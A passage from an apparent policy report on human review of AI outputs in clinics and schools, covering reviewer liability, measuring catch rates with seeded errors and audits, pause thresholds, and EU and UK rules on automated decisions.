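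Abulibdeh and colleagues propose three remedies. Clinicians would treat AI output as one input among several in a discussion, communities would have the authority to suspend harmful systems, and legal responsibility would move from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the software. The power to suspend a system would address a weakness of case-by-case review, because a nurse who rejects a bad output can't stop the system from producing more. It would work only if the community group received enough data to see a pattern of bad outputs. Discussing AI output is less promising where staff are short of time, since it takes longer than approving it.

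### Who is blamed when a reviewer signs an error

Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, argues that clinician oversight of AI moves responsibility for its safety from developers to doctors. In his example, an endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid lump by ultrasound and judges it a harmless cyst, but software flags it as probably cancer. If she follows the software, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrules it, she has to document and justify her decision and may face a lawsuit if the software turns out to be right.

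A missed cancer looks like negligence when the file contains an ignored warning, while a needless biopsy looks like caution and few patients would complain about it. A doctor who wants to avoid blame will therefore tend to agree with alarming outputs, even when her own judgement is better. In an insurance company, a reviewer may instead feel pressure to deny care, because she may have to explain herself to a manager if she approves too much.

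W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, also thinks too much is expected of individual clinicians. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports that he urges policymakers to reduce clinicians' role in overseeing AI. This could leave patients less protected if nobody else takes on the work. A patient whose doctor no longer checks the software depends entirely on the developer, the hospital and the regulator, and many hospitals did not evaluate their software's accuracy after deployment.

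*AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports on a brief in which the American Medical Association divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health care organisations, giving each distinct duties. As a physicians' organisation, the association has an interest in sharing the blame, but the principle is sound because each party can prevent errors that the others cannot.

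In a hypothetical case, software that drafts clinical notes writes "no known allergies" because nobody mentioned allergies aloud. A nurse approves the note, and a doctor later relies on it and prescribes penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it. The nurse could have found the allergy in the old record, but her manager allowed 40 seconds for each note. The developer had received complaints from other clinics about the software inventing the same phrase and had not fixed it or warned anyone. If the clinic only disciplines the nurse, the same error could happen to another patient, because the software and the time limit have not changed.

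Several kinds of responsibility can also apply at once. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) distinguishes legal liability, professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight. The nurse might have to answer to her licensing body even if a court ordered the clinic to pay the patient. Agyei describes an "accountability vacuum" when laws exist but nobody has clearly assigned these responsibilities or nobody carries them out. She proposes assigning duties for every stage of a system's life, including investigating incidents and giving patients ways to get an explanation and redress. Much of this is not yet law.

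A vulnerable patient may get redress only if someone else starts the investigation. A man with dementia will not ask why his note was wrong, and his family may never learn that software wrote it. The clinic should investigate such errors without waiting for a complaint, and record which version of the software produced the note, what the nurse could see on her screen and how much time she had.

It should also ask whether a competent colleague in the same position would have caught the error. In the experiment with drafted messages, most of the physicians missed any given serious fault. If one of those drafts had reached a real patient, replacing the physician who signed it would probably have made no difference.

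## Measuring whether review works

To know whether review protects anyone, a service has to measure its reviewers' catch rate, the share of defective outputs that they correct or reject. Signatures do not show this. The business adviser Mark Neely writes that a review step nobody has tested "is a signature" (Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*). With the catch rate, the service can estimate how many errors get through:

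errors that reach people = outputs × defect rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose software drafts 10,000 goals, 5% are defective and reviewers catch 60% of the defects. The number of defective goals that go into use is 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 200. Raising the catch rate to 80% would halve that number, and so would halving the defect rate if reviewers still caught 60%. But if reviewers became less alert because errors were rarer, and caught only 50%, 125 would get through. The formula leaves out good goals that reviewers make worse, so the service should count those separately.

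### What to record for each case

Five records are enough for most services. The example is an invented reading goal.

| Record | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| First judgement, where the reviewer makes one | "75 words a minute by May" | Shows whether she changed her mind after seeing the draft |
| Output and software version | "85 words a minute by May" | Lets an auditor count defects before and after an update |
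| Final decision | "75 words a minute by May" | Shows what reached the pupil |
| Reason for any change | "Draft used last spring's test" | Separates corrections from changes of style |
| Time spent | Nine minutes | Shows whether she could have opened the file |

A reviewer's first judgement shows what she thought before the software could influence her. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a study of ways to combine human and AI judgements, takes cases in which the two disagreed at first and calculates how often people then accepted the advice, separately for right and wrong advice. Suppose a therapist disagrees with the software in 40 cases, and later evidence shows that the software was right in 25 of them and she was right in 15. If she switches in 20 of the 25 and nine of the 15, she accepts 80% of the right advice but also gives up 60% of her own correct judgements. Her overall switching rate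 of 29 in 40 would not show this difference. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, makes the same criticism of simple agreement and switching rates.

If reviewers always see the draft first, the service can compare them with colleagues who work without it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) did this for court cases where one side had not responded. It counted the cases where assisted reviewers followed a wrong recommendation but unassisted reviewers got the answer right. Assisted reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes, and the benefit of its right advice outweighed the harm of its wrong advice. A school could ask a second teacher to write goals for ten pupils from their files alone, then compare these with the goals from the reviewed drafts.

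Review time is informative mainly when it is very short, as with the insurance doctors who averaged 1.2 seconds per refusal. A long review time proves little, because a teacher, for example, may have left the draft open while doing something else. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to build and test software, recommends comparing the median review time with the time allowed and checking decision records for missing fields.

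### Why override rates say little

A reviewer overrides an output by changing or rejecting it. Two hypothetical clinics each review 1,000 drafts, 100 of them defective, and have the same override rate.

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts overridden | 80 (8%) | 80 (8%) |
| Defective drafts among them | 70 | 20 |
| Sound drafts among them | 10 | 60 |
| Catch rate | 70% | 20% |
| Defective drafts that reach patients | 30 | 80 |

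An approval rate has the same weakness, since it is 92% in both clinics. But the override rate sets an upper limit on the catch rate. If 10% of drafts are defective and staff override only 2%, they catch at most a fifth of the defects. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* concludes that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. That is fair over hundreds of cases, but a teacher who reviews 12 drafts a year, with 5% defective, will more often than not see no defects that year.

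Clinicians who override an alert may not disagree with it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* analysed an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it 742 of the 1,243 times it appeared, but in 650 of those cases they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. The log doesn't show whether they did. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* notes that clinicians may also override an alert because it is a duplicate or the patient is a known exception.

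The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, advises organisations to log the reason for each override (*Human review*). *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* suggests separating override figures by ward, role and seniority. A specialist who overrides most alerts may be recognising useless ones, while a junior doctor who accepts most of them may need training.

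### How to use seeded errors

A service could measure the catch rate by finding every real defect in a sample of drafts and checking which ones reviewers corrected. But at a 5% defect rate, a sample of 200 drafts would contain only about ten. Seeded errors, which are known defects placed in the review queue and removed before they can reach anyone, provide more defects for less work.

1. Choose defects that the software has actually produced, in roughly the same proportions. Include omissions, which may be especially hard to spot, according to *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes. If reviewers catch 90% of wrong facts and 40% of omissions, a test with only wrong facts gives a catch rate of 90%. The true rate is 65% if half of the real defects are omissions.
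2. Put one defect into an otherwise sound draft, and ask a second expert to confirm that it is a defect. Include a few sound drafts too, to see how often reviewers make them worse.
3. Block the test draft so that nobody can send or file it. An invented patient may work in a large clinic, but a teacher who knows all her pupils would notice an invented one. In that case, a coordinator can alter a real pupil's draft, hold it after the teacher approves it and restore the correct text the same day.
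4. Tell staff that tests occur and how the service will use the results, but not which drafts are tests.
5. Tell the reviewer about the seeded error as soon as she has made her decision, then have her review the real draft. Otherwise she may find the seeded error and overlook a real one.
6. Check every test draft off a list to confirm that none has gone into use.

Seeding errors among live alerts about suicide or violence is risky, because a counsellor might leave a child in real danger to respond to a test. Testing reviewers on old cases or in announced drills is safer.

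If reviewers catch 30 of 50 seeded errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of roughly 46% to 72%. If the 5% defect rate is right, about 140 to 270 defective goals out of the 10,000 go into use. If the reviewers catch 35 of 50 the next term, they may not have improved. A single reviewer who catches three of five could have a true catch rate of about 23% to 88%, so managers should not rank staff on such results.

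### What other fields have learned

#### Airports

Airport security has used seeded errors on a large scale. Threat image projection adds images of bombs, guns and knives to the X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the officer finds them. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 officers at a European airport over four years. The system added an item to 2.9% of bags. The officers knew about the tests and got immediate feedback. After finding a projected item, they had to inspect the bag again without it.

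The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Officers who found more projected items also tended to find more real ones, so the projected images measured a relevant skill. But officers found only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they found of the projected ones. A service should expect its reviewers to catch a smaller share of real defects than of seeded ones.

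Part of the reason may be that some projected images look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found that an item was easier to spot when it lay at an odd angle to everything else, as it did in almost one image in six. The effect was small, and they estimated that the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% without it, instead of 11.7%. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* also found that some items appeared in places where a terrorist would not hide them because they would be too easy to find. A planted error in an education plan would also be too easy to find if it were the wrong pupil's name in capital letters.

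Buser and colleagues found that about 100 tests per officer were enough for a rough comparison, provided the images were sufficiently difficult. Decisions with consequences for an officer, such as compulsory retraining, required 214 tests on average. Officers' scores rose over the four years, perhaps partly because they had come to recognise the images. If a school reuses the same six errors, teachers will recognise them sooner because they will tell each other about them.

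#### Radiology

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested 14 radiologists who had agreed to take part. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, to the radiologists' ordinary work under fictitious names. They kept these cases out of official reports, and radiologists learned that a case was a test only if they tried to file a final abnormal report on it. No radiologist reported recognising a test case.

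In daily work, where cancer is rare, the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a single session, where half of the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. The session differed from clinical work in other ways, but the result fits earlier findings that people miss more when what they are looking for is rare. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in daily work, so those seven were visible on the mammograms.

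A practice session in which five of 12 drafts are faulty can show who needs help, but it will probably overstate the share of errors reviewers catch in daily work. When a service plants errors to test reviewers, it should keep them rare. Evans and colleagues' test cases, for example, raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%.

#### Pharmacies and content review

In Oregon, hospital pharmacy technicians can qualify to check other technicians' work. The *Technician Checking Validation Program (TCVP)* section of the Oregon Administrative Rules requires a pharmacist to introduce at least three errors into each test, record them and remove them before anyone distributes the medicines. Later tests are unannounced and take place monthly at first, then quarterly, then every six months if the technician keeps passing. A technician who makes more than one error in a later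 test must stop checking until they pass another.

A reviewer can have high overall accuracy and still miss a large share of the errors. To qualify to check medication carts, a trainee must be 99.8% accurate over 1,500 doses in five tests. With three introduced errors in each test, she could miss three of the 15 and still pass if she made no other mistakes, though she would have caught only 80% of the introduced errors. Similarly, if a school reports that "98% of approved goals were sound," the figure may reflect good software rather than good review.

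Pharmacy Times (2003) reported that independent double checks in simulations found 93% to 97% of artificial errors. Reviewers of therapy goals are unlikely to match this rate, because comparing a tablet with an order is much simpler than judging whether a goal suits a child.

Companies that employ people to moderate posts or label data often test them by mixing in items that experts have already judged. This works well for clear cases, but on a borderline post the moderator may be right and the expert wrong. The targets in an education plan are also a matter of judgement, so errors planted in plans to test reviewers should be plain mistakes, such as an outdated test score or a missing communication goal.

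### Auditing approved outputs

Seeded errors test only for faults that someone has thought of. To find others, a colleague can take a random sample of approved outputs and compare each with the person's records. She should not audit outputs she approved herself, since participants in a pharmacy simulation were significantly better at finding other people's mistakes than their own. If she also checks the original drafts, the audit provides the defect rate for the formula.

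As in the Utah acne pilot, a clean sample can still hide rare problems. If 1% of all approved goals were defective, the chance of seeing none in a random sample of 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A clean sample of 300 is thus compatible with a defect rate of about 1%, or 100 defective goals in 10,000. For other sample sizes, three divided by the number of cases approximates the highest defect rate compatible with a clean sample at the same 5% level.

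| Random cases checked, with no defects | Defect rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 25 | About 11% |
| 50 | About 6% |
| 100 | About 3% |
| 300 | About 1% |

Iowa Administrative Code's *TPV program quality assurance* (2025) applied to pharmacy technicians who check prescriptions. Every quarter, a pharmacist had to check 1% of each technician's prescriptions or 25, whichever was greater, and any technician responsible for an error had to retrain. A sample of 25 would probably miss a technician who makes a dangerous mistake once in 200 prescriptions.

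The audit can also show whether the seeded errors were realistic. If 5% of goals are defective and reviewers catch 60% of those, about 2% of approved goals should be defective, or six in a sample of 300. If the auditor finds 15, the seeded errors may have been easier to catch than real ones, or the software may have started producing more defective goals.

### Separate samples for small groups

A random sample can leave out the people who most need protection. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 goals are for pupils who do not speak. A sample of 300 would include one or two of these on average, and about one time in five it would include none. The school should read all 50, because it is unlikely to hear complaints about the bad ones.

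Catch rates can also differ between groups. The 30 of 50 seeded errors that were caught might include 28 of 40 for pupils who speak (70%) and two of ten for those who do not (20%). Ten errors are too few to measure the second rate well, so the interval runs from about 6% to 51%. But the gap is large enough that the school should act on it, perhaps by having a speech therapist review the goals of pupils who do not speak.

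Some disabilities are so rare that a school has only one or two pupils with them. Schools that use the same tool could combine their results, or one school could combine several years of results if the software has not changed much. Someone who knows the disability should do the audit. The school should also take care when publishing results, because a finding such as "one of two pupils had a defective plan" may identify the child.

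### Problems that show only across many cases

*Augmentation or erosion?* argues that a clinician at the bedside cannot check whether software is fair or whether its risk estimates are accurate. If one patient given a 10% risk stays well, that does not show whether the estimate was right, but if 300 of 1,000 such patients become ill, the estimates are far too low. Schlicker and colleagues likewise think that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to notice malfunctions and bias, because they can track changes over many patients.

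Hospitals have found faulty alerts in this way. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert meant to help nurses identify patients with suicidal thoughts and request an assessment. The alert relied on diagnoses such as depression in the patient's general problem list instead of the reason for admission, and gave nurses no action to take. A nurse who dismissed it once might have thought it was wrong about that patient, but someone comparing alerts across the hospital could see that it was badly designed.

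In a school, the coordinator can look for targets that are the same for almost everyone, goals that have become easier since an update, and needs that the drafts rarely address. She can also compare boys with girls, and speaking pupils with non-speaking ones. If one teacher approves everything, the coordinator should find out why.

Whoever finds a problem in an automated system needs the power to act on it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of hiring software that transcribes some applicants' speech less accurately and therefore assesses them badly. A person handling one application can ignore the software's assessment, while the people who oversee the whole system can stop it from assessing anyone.

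### When to pause the tool

A service should decide what results would trigger a return to manual review before it sees any, because once results arrive, people may already depend on the tool and find reasons to keep it. The ICO recommends documenting target accuracy and acceptable error rates in advance, and returning to manual review if automated decisions fall below the acceptable level. It also suggests agreeing how long manual review should stay in place while developers fix the fault.

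One case is enough to pause a tool if the error could seriously harm someone and might happen again. Examples include an invented allergy or a missed sign of self-harm. If even one seeded error reaches a patient, the service should pause its testing instead.

For less serious defects, the service has to choose how many it will tolerate in an audit before it pauses. Suppose it accepts that 2% of approved goals may be defective and audits 300, so it expects six defects. If it pauses at 11, it will do so in only about 4% of audits when the defect rate is still 2%, but it will miss a doubling of the rate about one time in three. If it pauses at nine, it will miss a doubling only about 15% of the time, but false alarms will also rise to about 15% of audits. Nine is probably better for vulnerable users, because a false alarm means some extra work for staff, while a missed problem may set a pupil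 back a year.

The service's next step depends on where the fault lies. If software has been sending progress summaries without prior approval and an audit finds too many defects, staff can go back to approving each summary before it is sent. But this helps only if they catch the defects. If they miss most of the seeded errors, or if the tool already required prior approval, they should do the work without the software until the problem is fixed. A major update, a new group of users or a sharp cut in review time should also lead to closer checks. For alerting software, *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* recommends considering withdrawal if the number of alerts keeps rising without a matching rise in the number staff act on.

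### A one-page plan for a small service

This plan is for a school or clinic where six people review about 600 drafted goals a year, or 200 a term. The numbers are a judgement about what such a service can manage.

| Check | Each term | Hours | When to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case records | Reviewers complete the five records for every goal | 3½ | If one person changes nothing and the audit finds defects in her cases, a supervisor reviews alongside her |
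| Seeded errors | The coordinator places one in each reviewer's queue, and makes three of the six omissions | 3 | If reviewers miss four or more, she places six more. If they again miss four, staff write goals without the software |
| Random audit | A colleague compares 25 drafts and their final versions with the files | 4 | One dangerous defect pauses that kind of goal the same day. Two lesser ones lead to an audit of 25 more |
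| Small groups | Someone with the right expertise reads every goal for pupils or patients who do not speak or have a rare disability | 2 | If the same defect appears twice, staff write that group's goals without the software |
| Patterns | The coordinator compares targets, missing needs and groups, before and after any update | 1 | If she cannot explain a change, staff check every draft for that fault |

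The work takes the whole team 13 to 14 hours a term in total. The coordinator and a deputy should both have written authority to pause the tool, so that one can act on a dangerous defect while the other is on holiday.

Six seeded errors a term are few enough for the review to resemble ordinary work, but they give only a rough estimate of the catch rate. Reviewers with a true catch rate of 60% would miss four or more in about one term in six, so the plan is to repeat the test before anyone stops using the software. If they caught 11 of 18 over a year, the true rate could be from about 39% to 80%. Three services that use the same tool could share their seeded errors and combine the results, giving them 54 tests a year and a wider choice of realistic mistakes.

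## European and British rules on human review

European and British rules on review mostly concern whether a person took a real part in a decision and what the organisation must do for the people affected. They do not set a catch rate. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone. The EU's AI Act adds duties for companies that supply certain software and organisations that use it. The UK kept the GDPR's rule on automated decisions after leaving the EU but replaced it in February 2026.

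An invented case shows how the rules differ. Sami is nine and has a language disorder. His school's software reads his test results, his teacher's notes and a psychologist's report, then drafts a support plan with four hours of specialist help a week, down from eight last year. His teacher doesn't open his file and approves the plan in 20 seconds, enough time to read about 80 words at an ordinary speed.

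| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22: automated decisions | In force since 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 4: staff knowledge of AI | In force since February 2025, relaxed in July 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26: human oversight in education and public services | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| The same articles for AI in medical devices | Apply from 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86: right to an explanation | Applies since 2 August 2026, perhaps with little effect before December 2027 |
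| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D: automated decisions | In force since 5 February 2026 |

### When a decision counts as solely automated

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a general prohibition, so it protects a child even if the parents have not objected. An automated decision to halve a child's specialist help is probably significant enough to fall under the rule, but a reminder about a parents' evening is not.

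The GDPR does not define how much a person must do before a decision stops being solely automated. Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require more than "a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the required level of involvement is still unclear, and that an outsider can rarely prove whether a person really made the decision.

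The prohibition has three exceptions: an organisation may let software decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. This intervention usually comes after the decision, so the decision still counts as automated even if the person can appeal.

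The conditions are stricter for health data. Software may decide alone using such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and the organisation must also protect the person's rights. Under the GDPR's introductory text, solely automated decisions with significant effects should not concern a child. The authorities do not read this as an absolute ban, but advise organisations to use the exceptions for children only where necessary, for example to protect a child's welfare.

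### When a score is the decision

In December 2023, the Court of Justice limited organisations' ability to argue that their software only makes a recommendation and a person decides (C-634/21). The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The agency said that it had only calculated the score and that the lender had made the decision.

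The court held that producing a credit score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, the applicant would have been poorly protected, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency would not have had to explain it.

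Laux and Ruschemeier read the ruling broadly. In their view, a decision can count as automated even if the person responsible had real power to change it, because the court looked at the whole process of granting a loan. It is less clear how far this applies to a teacher and a software tool in the same school. Accepting the recommended hours in 198 of 200 plans would suggest that teachers draw strongly on the software, unless the school could show what they had checked.

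In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data to reach the result. Providing a complicated formula does not meet this requirement, but explaining how different data would have changed the outcome may. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

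Sami's parents could act on an explanation such as "The software used last spring's language test. With this autumn's result, it would have recommended seven hours." But this right to an explanation applies only if the decision was automated, so the school could try to avoid giving one by insisting that the teacher's approval was a real review.

#### Sami's plan under the GDPR

The GDPR sets no minimum time for a review, and 20 seconds could be enough if most of the work came earlier. Suppose the teacher and the psychologist had met the day before and agreed on four hours, and the teacher had used the software only to write this up. The teacher would then have made the decision herself and spent the 20 seconds on a final check of the wording.

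In this case, the software chose the hours and the teacher approved them without looking at the evidence. That is probably a solely automated decision, whatever formal authority she had. The school would then need an exception, and it would struggle to find one. It has no contract with Sami that requires automation. Consent is doubtful because parents may feel unable to refuse a school. The psychologist's report is health data, so even a law that authorised the decision would have to serve a substantial public interest and protect Sami's rights. If people at a meeting discuss the hours and can change them before the plan takes effect, that meeting could provide the human involvement that the teacher's approval lacked.

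The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so a school relying on the details should check the current text.

### Which systems the AI Act treats as high-risk

The AI Act's rules on human oversight cover only systems that it classes as high-risk. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if medical device law requires an outside body to assess the product. This covers much of the software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The Act also lists sensitive uses that it classes as high-risk, including education and access to essential public services.

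The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* and *Essential Services* pages give examples for both areas. These examples come from draft guidelines, so the details could change. The Commission consulted on the draft until 23 June 2026, according to *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (datalawgy, 2026).

| System | Draft classification |
|---|---|
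| Recommends a placement and level of support for pupils with special needs | High-risk |
| Proposes grades that count towards a final mark | High-risk |
| Adapts reading material and pace for a pupil with dyslexia | Not high-risk |
| Watches corridors for bullying | Not high-risk, unless it identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data |
| Decides who gets limited hours of home care first | High-risk |
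| Sorts emergency patients by priority, without a clinical assessment | High-risk |
| Summarises medical reports for an official deciding on health benefits | Exempt, if the official reviews the relevant information in the reports |
| Checks claims on private health insurance | Outside the category for insurance |

The last row is relevant to the American disputes over insurers' refusals. If a European insurer used similar software to check claims, that use would fall outside the high-risk category for health insurance, which covers only risk assessment and pricing. Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply to the insurer's refusals.

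Adding a reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class, because the class depends on what the system is for. Freshfields, a law firm, notes that human involvement can still help a company argue for an exemption. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) lists the four grounds for one: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment. None of these applies if the system profiles people, meaning it uses their data to evaluate things such as their abilities or behaviour.

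Sami's software closely resembles the Commission's special needs example. It recommends a level of support and evaluates him from his data, so an exemption is unlikely. The Commission gives no example of a tool that only writes up goals a teacher has already chosen. Such a tool might well fall outside the high-risk class, although it could still harm a child if its draft included a need the child doesn't have.

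### What the Act requires of suppliers and schools

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the supplier, which the Act calls the provider, must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system. The supplier must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. The Act requires two people to confirm a result separately only for certain systems that identify people biometrically, so it does not require a second reader for Sami's plan.

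The organisation that uses the system has its own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend it if there is reason to think it poses a serious risk. The organisation has to tell people when it uses such a system to make, or help make, decisions about them, so Sami's parents would learn about the software even if the teacher had reviewed the plan thoroughly.

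Under Article 9 of the EU AI Act, suppliers must consider whether a high-risk system could harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. Public bodies and private providers of public services must assess the effects on fundamental rights before first using most of the listed systems. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* explains that this assessment covers who will be affected, how people will oversee the system, and how the organisation will respond if harm occurs. A school could use it to ask whether teachers can judge drafts for pupils who do not speak. The Act already bans AI that exploits people's age or disability to distort their behaviour in harmful ways.

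The European Commission's *Article 86* also lets people ask for a clear explanation of the software's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must be based on the output of a listed high-risk system and affect them significantly, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It need not be solely automated, so Sami's parents can still ask for an explanation if the school proves that the teacher's review was genuine.

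### How the dates have moved

Most of these duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days before that date. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI covered by product laws such as those on medical devices. The EU said this was because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

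If a supplier puts a system on the market before the new date and does not significantly change its design afterwards, the Act's rules for high-risk systems generally do not apply to it. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if they have not changed. A state school would probably count as a public authority, so if it already uses Sami's software, it may have until then. A private school using the same unchanged software might never have to comply.

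The right to an explanation keeps its original starting date of 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not apply until December 2027. This gap and the exemption for older systems make it uncertain whether the right can be used yet. Parents can cite Article 86 now, but since they can't count on it, it is safer to ask for an explanation under the GDPR as well.

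Organisations that use any AI system must already take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, including that of reviewers, taking into account the people on whom they use it. Before the July amendment, they had to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge as far as they could. They no longer have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The school may be in breach today if Sami's teacher has had no instruction at all, but it probably is not if she attended a short course and learned little.

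Once Article 26 applies, a school will find it harder to defend a teacher's 20-second approval of a plan. The article sets no minimum review time, but a school that gives a teacher ten minutes to review 30 plans has hardly given her the support it requires. The logs may also show how long she had each plan open.

### Awareness without its causes

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the AI Act names, and Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the way it does so. The supplier has to enable reviewers to be aware of the bias, but the bias occurs in the school or clinic. Its causes include tiredness, workload, poor training and the social environment, few of which the supplier controls. Because the supplier does control the screen and the instructions, it may decide that a warning is enough.

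The experiments support this criticism. Students who knew that drug alerts were sometimes wrong still followed them, and trained physicians who received flawed diagnoses followed those too. A notice that reads "AI can make mistakes" would not give Sami's teacher more time or access to Sami's file.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act already requires more than a notice, because Article 14 demands effective oversight. They also think that schools and clinics must help reviewers stay aware of automation bias, since Article 26 requires training and support. This reading is plausible, but Article 26 does not mention automation bias, and no court has settled the point.

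Enforcement would be difficult even on that reading. Awareness is a state of mind, and one bad approval does not prove bias, since a careful teacher can make a mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine the instructions reviewers received and when they made their decisions. 200 approvals of 20 seconds each would give an expert more evidence than Sami's alone.

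It can also be unclear what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier describe hiring software whose supplier treats a selection rate for women below 80% of the rate for men as a sign of unfairness. If an employer invites three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%, but inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. A reviewer who accepts the list may be biased towards the software or have good reasons. Support hours raise the same problem, because one specialist could reasonably recommend six and another eight.

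The exemptions create another gap. A supplier decides for itself, without prior approval, whether its system qualifies. If it does, Article 14 does not apply, even though people may rely on the system too much. For example, the Commission would exempt the tool that summarises medical reports because the official must review the information in the reports, but a good summary makes it tempting to skip that review. There is some control, since the supplier must document its reasoning and register the system, and authorities can ask to see the assessment. Laux and Ruschemeier would also require suppliers to address automation bias before claiming an exemption.

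The Act's cautious wording can be defended because researchers do not yet know which remedies work best in which settings, and a law that prescribed one could make a weak method compulsory. Pressing reviewers to resist software can also lead them to reject good advice.

Technical standards could be more specific than the Act and easier to update. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* describes their purpose as turning legal requirements into concrete processes. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, including biases other than automation bias. Suppliers, and ideally users, would then have to keep up with the evidence. Laux and Ruschemeier think testing every oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but they expect few to accept the cost and suggest a checklist verified by psychologists instead.

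A checklist would be inexpensive, but a school could tick every item and still miss most errors. A better standard for systems that affect vulnerable people would also require suppliers to report how many seeded errors typical reviewers caught and how much time they had. Schools could then compare products and see whether 20 seconds was enough. The July amendment may help with the other half of the problem, because the Commission must now issue guidelines on Article 26 as well as Article 14.

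### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles apply only to decisions from 5 February 2026 onwards, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When judging this, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. The parallel rule for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), uses the same words.

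The UK regulator, the ICO, published draft guidance on the new rules on 31 March 2026. Its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) page states that the older guidance will remain available until the final version replaces it. Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* reports that the ICO expected to finish the guidance later in 2026 and must then prepare a statutory code of practice. A school should check which version is current before relying on the details.

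The ICO's warnings to employers indicate what it expects of human review. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, the reviewer must be actively and genuinely involved, must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect, and must have the authority to change it. Many organisations seem unsure how to do this, and the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that they apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

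The larger change is that an organisation can now let software make many significant decisions without such involvement, if it has an ordinary legal basis for using the data. The ICO describes the reform as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

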